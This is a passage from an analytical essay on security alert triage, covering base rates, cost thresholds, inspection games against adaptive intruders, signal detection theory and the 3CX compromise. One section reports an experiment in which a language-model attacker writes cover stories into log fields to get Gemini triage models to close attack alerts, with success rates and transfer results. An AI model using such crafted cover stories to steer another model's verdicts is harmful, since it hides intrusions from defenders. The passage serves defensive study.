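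*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) uses the term "uninvestigated rate" for the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. An escalated alert that nobody opens does no more to stop an intruder than a dismissed one.

In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, halving the review team caused 77% of the alerts from a fixed threshold to expire before anyone reviewed them, and the share of fraud caught before settlement fell from 0.565 to 0.244. Under a policy that raised fewer alerts when the team was short of time, that share fell only from 0.516 to 0.402. Total losses under the two policies were about equal with the halved team, although the fixed threshold had done clearly better with a full team, partly because of a rule that blocked the most suspicious payments without review.

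When analysts can't review every alert, it makes sense to rank the alerts and work down the list until time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested simple rankings on eight datasets, most of them from test networks. They combined five signals, including the severity of the rule, how rarely it fires and how many different rules have fired on the same machine. On average, the combined ranking placed a random attack alert above a random benign one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone. They assumed that every alert takes the same time to review, which they acknowledge may be too simple.

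An intrusion can also be caught after one of its alerts is missed. Uetz and colleagues expect an attack with several steps to set off several rules, and an analyst needs to see only one of the alerts. Suppose an intrusion raises four more alerts and each has an independent 60% chance of reaching an analyst. The chance that the triager dismisses all four is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. If only that outcome leads to the $100,000 loss, the expected cost of missing one alert is about $2,600 and the threshold rises to 1.9%, which is high enough to justify closing even the unexplained alerts.

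But a triager who applied this reasoning to every alert would dismiss the other four too. The discount is sound only if something other than the same rule is likely to catch them. The chances also aren't independent, because one stolen account with one ticket number can give all five alerts the same benign explanation.

Some stages of an attack also raise very few alerts. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from two noisy web-scanning stages of a single campaign, and the other five come from service scanning and privilege escalation. A triager that missed 40% of the attack alerts would still have brought the campaign to an analyst more than 130 times. Tsegai and colleagues' own triage system, AIDA, missed only seven alerts, but four of them were among those five. An intruder who already has a password may skip the noisy scanning.

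The loss from a missed intrusion also depends on how long it lasts. Ulvila and Gaffney treat an undetected intrusion as a single loss, while the 2019 survey of defensive evaluations proposes an S-shaped curve in which the loss grows over time. On that view, the loss from missing an alert is the damage the intruder does before analysts act on another one, which may be small if that takes an hour and very large if it takes a month.

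False alarms may also make analysts worse at their work, although the experimental evidence is weaker than one might expect. In Layman and Roden's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people recruited at a university judged simulated alarms about one user logging in from two distant cities. For one group, half of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its median precision (the share of escalated alarms that were real) was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the other group.

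Most of that fall in precision is a base-rate effect. Someone who judged alarms as the median participant in the 50% group did would have had a precision of only about 0.4 in the other group, because 7 of its 50 alarms were real, compared with 25 of 50 in the first group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they caught. However, the sessions lasted about an hour, and Layman and Roden note that an earlier study of malicious emails found that detection fell only when 99% of the signals were harmless.

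According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, an experienced analyst's ability to spot threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* reports that analysts who see many false alarms develop a "no threat" bias. Passing more alerts to people can therefore produce the same lean towards benign explanations that critics object to in models. It also makes each escalation less valuable. If tired analysts recognise only half of the intrusions they receive, an escalation prevents only half the loss on average, and the threshold for closing an alert in the example doubles to 0.1%.

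### Looking for more evidence first

A triager can also look for more evidence before deciding, for instance by searching the logs for what the account did next. Suppose a check costs c and finds an intrusion, if there is one, with probability r, which is the check's recall. It is worth making on an alert that the triager would otherwise dismiss if

p × r × M > c

where c includes the cost of any false alarms that the check raises. For an explained alert p × M is $11, so even a perfect check by a $50 analyst is not worth its price. This is the result that the closing threshold gave.

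A language model can investigate an alert for much less than the $50 in the threshold formula. Tsegai and colleagues put the cost of an AIDA investigation at about $0.11 per alert. At that cost and with AIDA's error rates, an investigation pays for itself when the probability of intrusion is above about one in 140,000. The threshold would be about one in 900,000 if AIDA made no mistakes, but it caught 96.9% of attack alerts and escalated about 12 of the 1,022 benign ones. Those escalations add about $0.59 in analyst time for each benign alert it investigates.

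An explained alert has a one in 8,992 chance of being a real attack, so a triager with access to such a check should no longer close these alerts based on the explanation. Investigating all 8,992 would cost about $9,400 ($1,000 to run the model, $5,300 for false alarms and $3,100 for the remaining risk of a miss), compared with $100,000 for closing them all immediately.

AIDA's error rates come from a benchmark and could be much worse on alerts for which an intruder has prepared a benign explanation. But if its cost and false alarms stayed the same, the check would still be worth its cost even if it found only about one in sixteen of the intrusions among the explained alerts. The cost of an analyst's time was the main reason for closing these alerts without a further look, and it is a much weaker reason when a model can do the check for $0.11.

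For some classes of alert, the prior is still enough to justify closing an alert without investigating it. Excluding its one noisy machine, the Illinois centre had a rate of about one in a million. At that rate, with a miss cost of $100,000, p × M is about $0.09, which is less than an investigation costs.

The value of a check also depends on where its evidence comes from. If an intruder has copied a real ticket number, looking up the ticket confirms that it exists, just as it would for the administrator. That result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the check is useless even if it takes no effort. Searching for activity that the ticket does not explain could give different results for the intruder and the administrator.

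After each check, the triager can update the probability of an intrusion and decide whether another check is worth its cost, a procedure known as sequential testing. If AIDA found nothing wrong with an explained alert, its probability of being an intrusion would fall to about one in 286,000, and a second check at the same price would not be worth the cost. An unexplained alert with a clean result would still have a probability of 0.028%. That is too low to justify an analyst's time, but the expected loss of $28 would justify another cheap check if it could detect intrusions that the first one missed.

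In Ulvila and Gaffney's Air Force example, adding a second detector identical to the first but with independent errors reduces the expected cost from 0.009 to less than 0.003 per session. Checks by the same language model, however, are likely to share errors. Tsegai and colleagues tested five other ways of organising an investigation, all with one model. On average, these missed 54% of the attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, the number of attack alerts missed by all five would have been at most about ten out of 225, but it was 26.

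Gathering evidence gives an intruder time to continue. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the optimal time to wait for more signals before acting on one. That rule is hard to apply in many situations, so the paper also offers a short-sighted version, which did better in simulations than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of signals. An AIDA investigation takes about 13 seconds, so the delay matters much less when a model checks an alert than when the alert waits hours for an analyst.

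## How intruders who choose their disguise change the odds

In the example of 10,000 alerts, the benign explanation is reassuring because it comes with 90% of the benign alerts and only 10% of the intrusions. Intruders can raise that 10% by arranging cover stories. This is adversarial selection, in which an opponent chooses which cases the defender sees and how they look. It can weaken the explanation as evidence and make the defender's own records a poor guide to the next quarter.

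### Two effects of adversarial selection

Suppose intruders learn to use an administrator's account during working hours and to quote a ticket number, so that 9 of the 10 intrusions come with the explanation instead of 1. The rule still fires 10,000 times, and 10 of the alerts are still intrusions. But 9 of the 9,000 explained alerts are now intrusions, which raises their intrusion rate from 0.011% to 0.1%. The explanation is now equally common among intrusions and benign alerts, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it has no value as evidence.

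The new rate is above the closing threshold of 0.05%. Dismissing an explained alert now has an expected cost of $100, compared with about $50 for escalating it. If the triager keeps dismissing explained alerts and escalating the rest, the total cost grows with the number of intruders who have a cover story:

| Intrusions with the explanation | Likelihood ratio | Intrusion rate among explained alerts | Total cost |
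|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.11 | 0.011% | $149,950 |
| 4.5 of 10 (an average) | 0.5 | 0.05% | about $500,000 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.1% | $949,950 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.11 | 0.11% | $1,049,950 |

Escalating everything costs $499,500, and the policy costs more than that once about 4.5 of the ten intrusions have the explanation. In the last row, the policy is worse than dismissing everything, because the triager pays for 999 false alarms and catches no intruders.

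This effect has a limit. The explanation comes with 90% of benign alerts, so its likelihood ratio cannot rise above 1/0.9, or 1.11, even if every intruder copies it. Copying can make a very common explanation worthless as evidence, but only a rarer one can become strong evidence of an intrusion. If 1% of benign alerts mention an emergency procedure and half of intrusions come to mention it, the ratio is 50, and the innocent-sounding detail is a reason to escalate.

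So far the triager's only mistake is using an out-of-date figure, which better records could correct. The other effect is harder to correct because intruders respond to the triager's policy. If the team sees the 0.1% rate and starts escalating every explained alert, intruders no longer gain anything by citing a ticket number, and the rate may fall to almost nothing. If the team then sees the lower rate and goes back to dismissing these alerts, intruders will start using cover stories again. Each quarter's records are accurate for the policy then in place, but they are a poor guide to what intruders will do once the policy changes.

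Any class of activity that a team stops reviewing can attract intruders in this way. The US government's guidance on living off the land, for example, criticises broad exceptions for PsExec. Administrators do use the tool regularly, but such an exception makes it one of the safest ways for an intruder to move between machines.

### The inspection game

Game theorists analyse this situation as an inspection game. In the textbook version from van Binsbergen and Marx's *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (2007), a firm decides whether to inspect a worker, and the worker decides at the same time whether to work or shirk. Working takes effort g. The firm pays a wage w unless it catches the worker shirking, and each inspection costs the firm h.

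If the worker shirks with probability x, an inspection costs the firm h and saves it xw in wages on average, so the firm is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when x = h/w. If the firm inspects with probability y, shirking saves the worker effort worth g but loses them yw in wages on average, so the worker is indifferent between shirking and working when y = g/w. With a wage w of 100, effort g worth 40 and an inspection cost h of 10, the worker shirks 10% of the time and the firm inspects 40% of the time.

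This pair of probabilities is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Van Binsbergen and Marx show why no other pair is stable. If the firm expects the worker to shirk with probability above h/w, it should always inspect. But a worker who is always inspected never shirks, and then the firm has no reason to inspect.

The same reasoning applies to the explained alerts. Let q be the share of them that the triager escalates. An intruder with a cover story gains G if the triager dismisses the alert and loses L if an analyst sees it, and an intruder who stays away gains nothing. The intruder is indifferent when

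(1 − q) × G = q × L, or q = G / (G + L)

Dismissing and escalating an explained alert cost the same when the intrusion rate among these alerts equals the closing threshold of 0.05%. With 8,991 benign alerts in the class, that rate is about 4.5 intrusions a quarter. If there are fewer, the triager saves money by escalating less, which attracts more intruders. If there are more, the triager escalates more, which drives some intruders away.

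If a successful intrusion is worth $20,000 to the intruder and being caught costs $60,000 in lost access, tools and preparation, the triager escalates 25% of the explained alerts in equilibrium. That share depends on the intruder's gains and losses, and the number of intrusions depends on the triager's costs.

At this equilibrium the triager is indifferent between dismissing and escalating, so handling the explained alerts costs as much as escalating all of them, about $450,000 a quarter. Dismissing them all cost $100,000 when only one intruder happened to have the explanation. The explanation therefore saves the defender nothing once enough intruders can copy it and respond to the triager's policy.

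At these costs, escalating a class of alerts is worthwhile only if it contains more than one intrusion per 2,000 benign alerts. More intrusions can therefore go unescalated under a noisy rule than under a quiet one, even if the triager uses the right threshold for both.

The defender can do better by committing to a policy in advance. Van Binsbergen and Marx note that if the firm can announce an inspection rate slightly above g/w and stick to it, the worker always works. For this defender, that means escalating a random sample of slightly more than 25% of the explained alerts. If intruders know this, they have no reason to use the cover story, and the defender pays only for about 2,250 false alarms, or $112,000 a quarter.

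Such a commitment is hard to keep. If it works, every escalated alert is a false alarm, and thousands of reviews find nothing. Someone who treated those results as a base rate would recommend ending the reviews, and the intrusions would come back. The commitment also fails if intruders can't observe how often the triager escalates.

Automated investigation makes it much cheaper to commit to investigating every explained alert. At AIDA's price and false-alarm rate, this would cost about $6,300 a quarter. With the invented gains and losses above, the policy would deter intruders if it caught more than 25% of those with a cover story.

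### Decision theory against an opponent

The closing threshold comes from decision theory, which treats the probability of intrusion as a fact for the triager to estimate. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argues that this is the wrong method against a rational opponent. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the probability of rain, because the decision doesn't affect the rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who may adjust their patrols in response. Tsebelis calls treating the second problem like the first the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who at first faced only nature.

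Tsebelis concludes that in games like the inspection game, where no pair of fixed choices is stable, changing one player's costs or rewards changes the opponent's equilibrium behaviour but not the player's own. Raising the penalty for a crime therefore leaves the crime as frequent as before and makes enforcement less frequent.

In the triage example, doubling the intruder's loss to $120,000 would cut the share of explained alerts that the triager escalates from 25% to about 14%, but there would still be 4.5 intrusions a quarter. Doubling the cost of a miss to $200,000 would halve the intrusions to about 2.2, and the triager would still escalate 25%. A higher miss cost makes the triager more willing to escalate, but in equilibrium intruders respond by using the cover story less, until the escalation rate returns to its original level. This complicates the common argument that triagers should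 escalate more because misses are expensive.

The political scientists William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook disputed this analysis in an exchange with Tsebelis, published as *Crime and Punishment* (1990). Bianco thought the model should be a repeated game, not one played once. Ordeshook argued that a proper model needed more than two players and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Tsebelis replied with a further defence of his original analysis.

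Both objections to the model matter for triage. A security team faces intruders repeatedly, so it can make its commitment credible by building a reputation for reviewing alerts with benign explanations. Intruders also differ. An escalation rate of 25% would deter the one in the example, but a state-backed group that valued access at $1 million and lost only $60,000 if caught would keep trying until the rate reached 94%. The exact equilibrium is therefore less believable than the general point that intrusions tend to move towards alerts that nobody reviews.

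Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined what the base-rate fallacy costs a firm balancing detection against false alarms. They compared a firm that uses decision theory, with a fixed probability of attack, to one that uses game theory and expects hackers to react. The game-theory firm had lower costs in most circumstances, because decision theory often made the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The 2004 journal version, *Configuration of Detection Software*, reached the same conclusion for fraud detection more widely.

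However, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan also found that a firm using decision theory does at least as well as one using game theory if the two methods recommend sufficiently similar settings. The journal version limits this result to games where both sides move at the same time. Game theory also requires estimates of what each opponent gains and loses, which are difficult to obtain. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan consider the probability of attack easier to estimate. The recorded probability is easier to estimate, but in alert triage the records leave out intrusions that the team missed.

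In reply, Van Binsbergen and Marx argue that decision analysis can handle many strategic problems if the analyst chooses its inputs carefully. Suppose one side moves first, the other side sees the move, and each possible move has a single best response. The first mover can then draw an ordinary decision tree and give the opponent's best response to each option a probability of 1. The result is identical to the game-theoretic one. Van Binsbergen and Marx blame the poor results of decision theory in the earlier comparison on its naive assumption about how users respond.

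The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Using Bayes' rule in triage is not a fallacy, but it is a mistake to assume that cover stories will be as common under a new closing rule as they were last quarter. The triager should instead estimate how many intruders would have a given benign explanation if the team dismissed every alert that came with it.

Van Binsbergen and Marx concede that simultaneous games without a stable pair of fixed choices are harder. The decision maker must be able to randomise, and the analyst needs one tree for each player, with each player's expectations matching what the other actually does. The analyst can try to reach that match by adjusting the trees in turn, but this may never converge, just as the team keeps switching between dismissing and escalating explained alerts.

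Van Binsbergen and Marx also corrected the solution to Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's game, in which a firm chooses how sensitive to make its detector and how often to investigate, and a user then decides whether to commit fraud. In the original solution, the firm investigates every alarm and nothing else, and sets the detection rate equal to the user's gain from fraud divided by the penalty for being caught. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan reasoned that the user would then strictly prefer to be honest. Van Binsbergen and Marx point out that if this were true, the firm could save money by detecting slightly less. In equilibrium, the user is indifferent between honesty and fraud but never commits fraud.

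The correction barely changes the recommended setting. That setting does not include a base rate, because how often fraud occurs depends on the firm's choice. A triager in the same position could not start by looking up how rare intrusions are.

### Evaluating a detector when the base rate is uncertain

Most defenders know too little about their intruders to solve a game exactly. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, offer a method that needs only limits on what intruders might do. They observe that intruders can partly control three quantities that evaluations usually treat as fixed. Intruders set the base rate by how often they attack. They can also lower the detection rate with new or disguised attacks and raise the false-alarm rate by sending harmless traffic that sets off alarms.

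When the base rate is merely uncertain, Cárdenas and colleagues plot a detector's detection rate against the share of its alarms that are correct, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. Their example covers base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. A buyer can then see whether the detector is acceptable across the whole range.

When an intruder can influence the base rate, the evaluator sets a range for it and estimates how many attacks might escape the detector and how many extra false alarms the intruder might trigger. The evaluator then calculates the highest expected cost an intruder could cause within those limits, and picks the detector or setting that makes this worst-case cost lowest.

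One of their examples shows why the best policy can be random. A monitoring program watches whether devices in a network forward other devices' messages. It reports 75% of the messages a device drops, but also 50% of the messages it forwards. Both kinds of error count equally, and a selfish device drops messages at whatever rate causes the most errors. If the operator always believes the monitor, the device can forward everything and the operator will be wrong half the time. If the operator dismisses one report in five, at random, the error rate is 40% whatever the device does.

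They also tried the method on recorded computer activity from a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detectors. Their simple detector raised an alarm when a program received an unusually long input, and they set the cost of a miss at 850 and a false alarm at 100. On two weeks of data with 13 attacks, the best limit on input length caught all of them at an expected cost of 0.028 per program run. On three other weeks, the cost with the same limit was 0.069, even though attacks were less than half as common.

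They then repeated the evaluation, assuming that 10% of attacks would escape detection and that normal activity would set off new false alarms once in 10,000 runs. This gave a much higher limit, with a worst-case cost of 0.052. The actual cost on the other three weeks was 0.027. The data came from a staged evaluation in which the attackers did not react to the detector, so this tests how well the method copes with change more than with opponents who adapt.

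The less sensitive detector ranked higher under the more pessimistic evaluation. The first limit had failed partly because ordinary programs such as search tools ran with long inputs and caused false alarms. Preparing for the worst case therefore doesn't always mean escalating more, because the worst case can include a flood of harmless alerts.

For the 10,000 alerts, a cautious evaluator might assume that between one and nine of the ten intrusions have the benign explanation. Dismissing explained alerts could then cost as much as $949,950, while escalating everything always costs $499,500, so escalating everything has the lower worst-case cost. If the evaluator is confident that no more than four intrusions will have the explanation, dismissing the explained alerts has the lower worst-case cost. Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledge the danger of being too pessimistic. In this example, if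 intruders never adapt, the cautious policy costs about $350,000 a quarter more than dismissing the explained alerts.

### An attacker that revises its cover story

Canale measured how far an adaptive attacker can push a language model that triages alerts towards the benign reading. It used 46 simulated attack cases in which the attacker controlled some of the text in the logs, such as a command line or the stated reason for using emergency access. A language model played the attacker. It wrote text for those fields, learned only whether the triager had closed the case, and tried again if the case was still open.

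The triagers were two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4. The attacker had eight attempts per case against flash-lite and four against Gemini 4, where a budget limit meant it reached only 28 of the cases. Flash-lite closed 19 of its 46 attack cases and Gemini 4 closed 4 of its 28 before the attacker had written anything, so the attacker worked on the rest.

Canale also repeated the test with a policy limit that let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection system's risk score was below 0.9.

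| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the attacker worked on | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |
| Closed within four attempts, with the policy limit | 22% | 8% |
| Closed within eight attempts, with the policy limit | 30% | not tested |

Within eight attempts, the attacker got 15 of the 27 cases past flash-lite, and the policy limit reduced that to 8. Gemini 4 closed four cases, all on the first attempt, and the limit reduced that to two. The figures for Gemini 4 are too small to show how much the limit helps. The attacker was a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

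The successful texts were cover stories, whereas direct commands to the triager had almost never worked in a separate test. The triager had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data, which is a sensible defence against commands. But a cover story is a claim about the purpose of the activity, and the triager still has to decide how much weight to give it. An intruder who controls a field can write whatever an administrator would write there, so the text alone should have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

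Canale reports that 85% of attempts against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4 led the model to call the case malicious. The attacker in the experiment could retry without penalty, but on a real network each failure could bring an analyst to the machine. With a single attempt, an attacker would have got 25 of 46 cases past flash-lite and 8 of 28 past Gemini 4, including the cases that needed no added text. Both rates are well below the 75% chance of dismissal that the intruder in the inspection game above needed to make an attempt worthwhile.

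An intruder could avoid this risk by practising on another model first. To test this, Canale took the 227 texts written against the two Gemini models and replayed them on two versions of a smaller model trained for triage. One version closed 28% of the cases without the texts and 36–40% with them. The other closed 15% without them and 13–21% with them. So a typical text transferred poorly. But picking the best available text for each case raised the second version's closures from 5 to 11 of 34, which suggests that practice helps an intruder who can tell which text will work.

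### The 3CX compromise

In March 2023, intruders used a trusted company's software as their disguise. 3CX makes a desktop app for office phone calls, and MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* reports that the company has more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users. The intruders first got into 3CX through an employee who had downloaded a tampered copy of a discontinued trading program. They then compromised the systems 3CX used to build its Windows and Mac apps, so customers received malware in official updates.

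Security products first detected the compromise on 22 March, according to *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* by NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre. Goodin's (2023) Ars Technica article, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, reports that on that day a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was "seeing this issue with other A/V vendors", and that 3CX's support team knew about the alerts but did nothing for a week.

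Fortinet, whose security software some customers used, says that many organisations took the alerts for false positives and set exceptions. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes the same doubt among specialists. Palo Alto's product had blocked the update, and the company's researchers needed almost a day to work out why it had stopped a legitimate, signed update from a trusted vendor. Some customers overrode the block. The company tells the story to advertise its product, but the admission that its own researchers were puzzled is unflattering and probably accurate. Other security companies announced the compromise on 29 March.

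The customers who made exceptions had reasons that would usually have been good. Security products sometimes flag harmless updates, and this one came from the vendor with a valid digital signature, which shows that a file came from the holder of the vendor's signing certificate. But SentinelOne (2023) reported that the intruders' files were signed as well. A valid signature makes it unlikely that someone tampered with a file after its release, but it does almost nothing to rule out tampering by someone inside the company that released it.

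The app's behaviour was better evidence. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON’s supply chain attack* warned customers of every security product not to make exceptions for alerts about 3CX running injected code in other processes. An app for phone calls has little innocent reason to do that, regardless of who signed it. The exceptions also did more harm than dismissing individual alerts would have, because an exception closes later alerts too, including any about the intruders' next steps.

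The mistake did most customers little harm. 3CX said in its statement that the vast majority of affected systems had the files but were never infected further, because the intruders chose which victims would receive the next stage of malware. The company had an interest in saying so, but MITRE ATT&CK also reports that only a subset of systems were affected and that the intruders went on to pursue defence and cryptocurrency companies. The harm from a miss therefore depended on whether the intruders were targeting that customer.

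The 3CX compromise doesn't show how often customers are wrong to dismiss an alert about a signed update. It is famous partly because the usual explanation, a false positive, was wrong. People rarely write reports about the false positives that customers correctly ignore.

### Intruders who do not adapt, and evidence they cannot change

In the inspection game, intruders know which alerts the triager dismisses and choose how their activity looks. Many real intruders probably don't. The intruder behind most of the intrusion alerts at the Illinois centre was scanning other networks and guessing passwords, and so made little attempt to pass for an administrator. However, well-disguised intruders are less likely to appear in such records, so known intrusions make intruders seem more careless than they are.

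Dismissing alerts that have a benign explanation can still be the cheaper policy when only some intruders adapt their disguise. If 90% of the intruders who adapt have the benign explanation, and 10% of the others have it by chance, dismissal remains cheaper until about 44% of intruders adapt. That assumes a miss costs $100,000. If a miss costs $300,000, the limit falls to about 6%.

A large network with few intrusions may not have enough intruders to reach the threshold. The Illinois centre had about 7 million benign triggers in the period studied. At the costs in the example, escalating them all would be worthwhile only if at least about 3,500 intrusion alerts were hidden among them. The centre found 1,114 intrusion alerts, disguised or not. This supports dismissing the benign triggers as a group, but not every class of them, because intruders could choose to imitate a smaller class and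 make it dangerous to dismiss.

Intruders also have limited knowledge of the triager. In Canale's experiment, the attacker learned the verdict after every attempt. A real intruder usually sees only whether someone intervenes. If no one does, the triager may have dismissed the alert, or it may still be waiting in a queue.

An intruder can disguise only the evidence they can write or arrange. Google Cloud describes an intruder who probably named a malicious program after an old Debian Linux tool to make it look legitimate. The program then ran a command to confirm that it had full control of the machine. Analysts at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reviewed the resulting alert and recognised the intrusion. The intruder could choose the program's name but could not run that command without leaving a record of it.

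Canale found something similar when the adaptive attacker faced a complete detection system. The attacker hid none of seven attacks, because each had also raised an alert that the attacker could not influence. An intruder can reduce such traces by doing only what the administrator's job would plausibly involve, but that also limits the damage. Someone who keeps to a stolen account's normal hours, machines and volumes of data will take longer to steal a database, which gives the defender more time to notice.

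## Tests that separate a bias from an accurate leaning

Accurate and biased triagers both dismiss most alerts, so their dismissal rates don't distinguish them. Psychologists who study how people search for rare things have the same problem, so they use signal detection theory. It separates a person's ability to distinguish hostile cases from benign ones and the amount of evidence they want before calling a case hostile.

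### Sensitivity and criterion

In the simplest version of signal detection theory, each alert gives the triager some amount of evidence of intrusion. The amounts follow a bell curve for benign alerts and another of equal width, with a higher average, for intrusions. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The triager escalates every alert with evidence above a cutoff. The criterion, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the two centres, so a positive c means a leaning towards dismissal and a negative c means a leaning towards escalation.

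An evaluator can calculate both from the share of intrusions that the triager escalates, H, and the share of benign alerts that it escalates, A. The function z turns a share into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28:

d′ = z(H) − z(A)

c = −[z(H) + z(A)] / 2

In the example of 10,000 alerts, dismissing explained alerts and escalating the rest catches 90% of intrusions and escalates 10% of benign alerts. This rule has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. The c of 0 means it has no leaning, even though it dismisses almost 90% of alerts.

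The best criterion follows from the closing threshold, which in odds is F/M, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The triager should therefore escalate when the likelihood ratio is above [P(B) / P(I)] × [F / M]. With two equal bell curves, evidence at a distance x from the midpoint has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x), so the cheapest cutoff is

c* = ln( [P(B) / P(I)] × [F / M] ) / d′

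Rare intrusions raise c* and expensive misses lower it. Suppose a triager sees graded evidence with a d′ of 2.56, the base rate is 0.1% and a false alarm costs $50:

| Cost of a miss | Best criterion c* | Intrusions dismissed | Benign alerts escalated, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.69 | 92% | fewer than 1 |
| $5,000 | 0.90 | 35% | about 150 |
| $100,000 | −0.27 | 6% | about 1,560 |
| $1,000,000 | −1.17 | 0.7% | about 4,550 |

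All four triagers are equally good at telling intrusions from benign alerts. When both errors are equally bad, the best one dismisses 92% of intrusions, because even an alert that looks quite suspicious is usually one of the 9,990 harmless ones. A strict criterion is therefore a bias only if it is stricter than c* for that network. Even then, the gap between the two criteria doesn't show whether the triager misjudged the probabilities or considers misses less serious than the network's owner does.

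### Rare targets in visual search

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage for targets. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, and 30% when they appeared in only 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

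*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts. Most experiments used target rates between 2% and 5%, far above the base rates common in alert triage.

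There is a good case that this shift is rational. It goes in the direction the formula for c* requires, and Caruso and colleagues found that it grows with the difference in prevalence. It is also larger when searchers learn after every trial whether they were right, which teaches them how rare the targets are.

By this formula, Wolfe's volunteers may even have shifted their criterion too little. If, for illustration, they also flagged 7% of the harmless bags at 50% prevalence, their d′ would be 2.95. At 1% prevalence, the criterion that minimizes total errors would then be 1.56, and a searcher using it would miss 53% of targets. In 10,000 bags, that searcher would make about 65 errors, compared with 700 for one who kept the old criterion. But if missing a weapon is 99 times as bad as a needless search, the greater harm exactly offsets the rarity, so the criterion should not move at all and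 missing 30% of weapons would be a serious mistake.

Some of the misses may have little to do with weighing evidence. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Such lapses can look like a strict criterion. If the searcher in the illustration answered "nothing there" without looking on a quarter of trials, both the hits and the false alarms would fall by a quarter. The calculated d′ would fall to 2.14 and c would rise from 0 to 0.55, even though the searcher required no more evidence than before. A model that closes alerts without investigating them would produce the same pattern.

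Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues explain that the bursts lead people to expect more targets than there are. This wrong base rate can improve decisions when misses are very harmful.

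### Presuming honesty

Lie detection researchers have had a similar dispute over people's tendency to believe what others tell them, long called the truth bias. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine writes that he first attributed this tendency to lazy or flawed thinking and blamed it for people's poor ability to detect lies. He later decided it was functional, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without trust. He replaced "bias" with "default" in the theory's name, partly because "bias" sounds negative.

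On this theory, people believe others without considering that they might be lying until some trigger makes them suspicious. Levine accepts that this leaves them open to deception but thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile. Defenders of a benign-leaning triager make the same argument.

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, agrees that believing people is often sensible but denies that it is a default. He argues that when a statement offers few useful clues, people rely on what they know about the situation, leaning towards belief if most speakers in it are honest and towards disbelief if most are liars. He cites studies in which police officers, who expect suspects to lie, showed a lie bias. Levine has never found a lie bias in his own data.

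The formula for c* supports Street's account of when a leaning makes sense. It divides by d′, so the prior matters most when the evidence barely separates the two kinds of case, and much less when the evidence is strong. As an example of strong evidence, Street describes an experiment in which people who knew a speaker's motive judged almost perfectly. He adds that a sensible leaning can still be inaccurate, because people can be wrong about how common lies are in their situation.

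Street also complains that truth-default theory is hard to test. Its list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that makes someone suspect a lie can be called a trigger afterwards. The claim that a triage model would escalate "if something were really suspicious" has the same weakness unless the model's developers state in advance what would count as suspicious. Levine and Street have since compared their theories in a joint article, *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

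### Auditors and their clients

Auditors are closer to the triager's position than people in ordinary conversation are, because they check the accounts of managers who may be hiding fraud from them. They disagree about whether to start from a neutral stance, which assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty, or from presumptive doubt, which assumes some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise. PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the general standard for audits of listed companies in the United States, takes the neutral stance and also tells auditors not to settle for "evidence that is less than persuasive".

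Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, gave 96 auditors from one large firm in the Netherlands two questionnaires, one reflecting neutrality and the other measuring distrust of people. Distrust was the better predictor of sceptical judgments, particularly when the client's controls were weak. The researchers took this as support for presumptive doubt, since auditing standards call for more scepticism when risk is higher. But they predicted how sceptical the auditors were, not how much fraud the auditors would catch or how many honest clients they would trouble.

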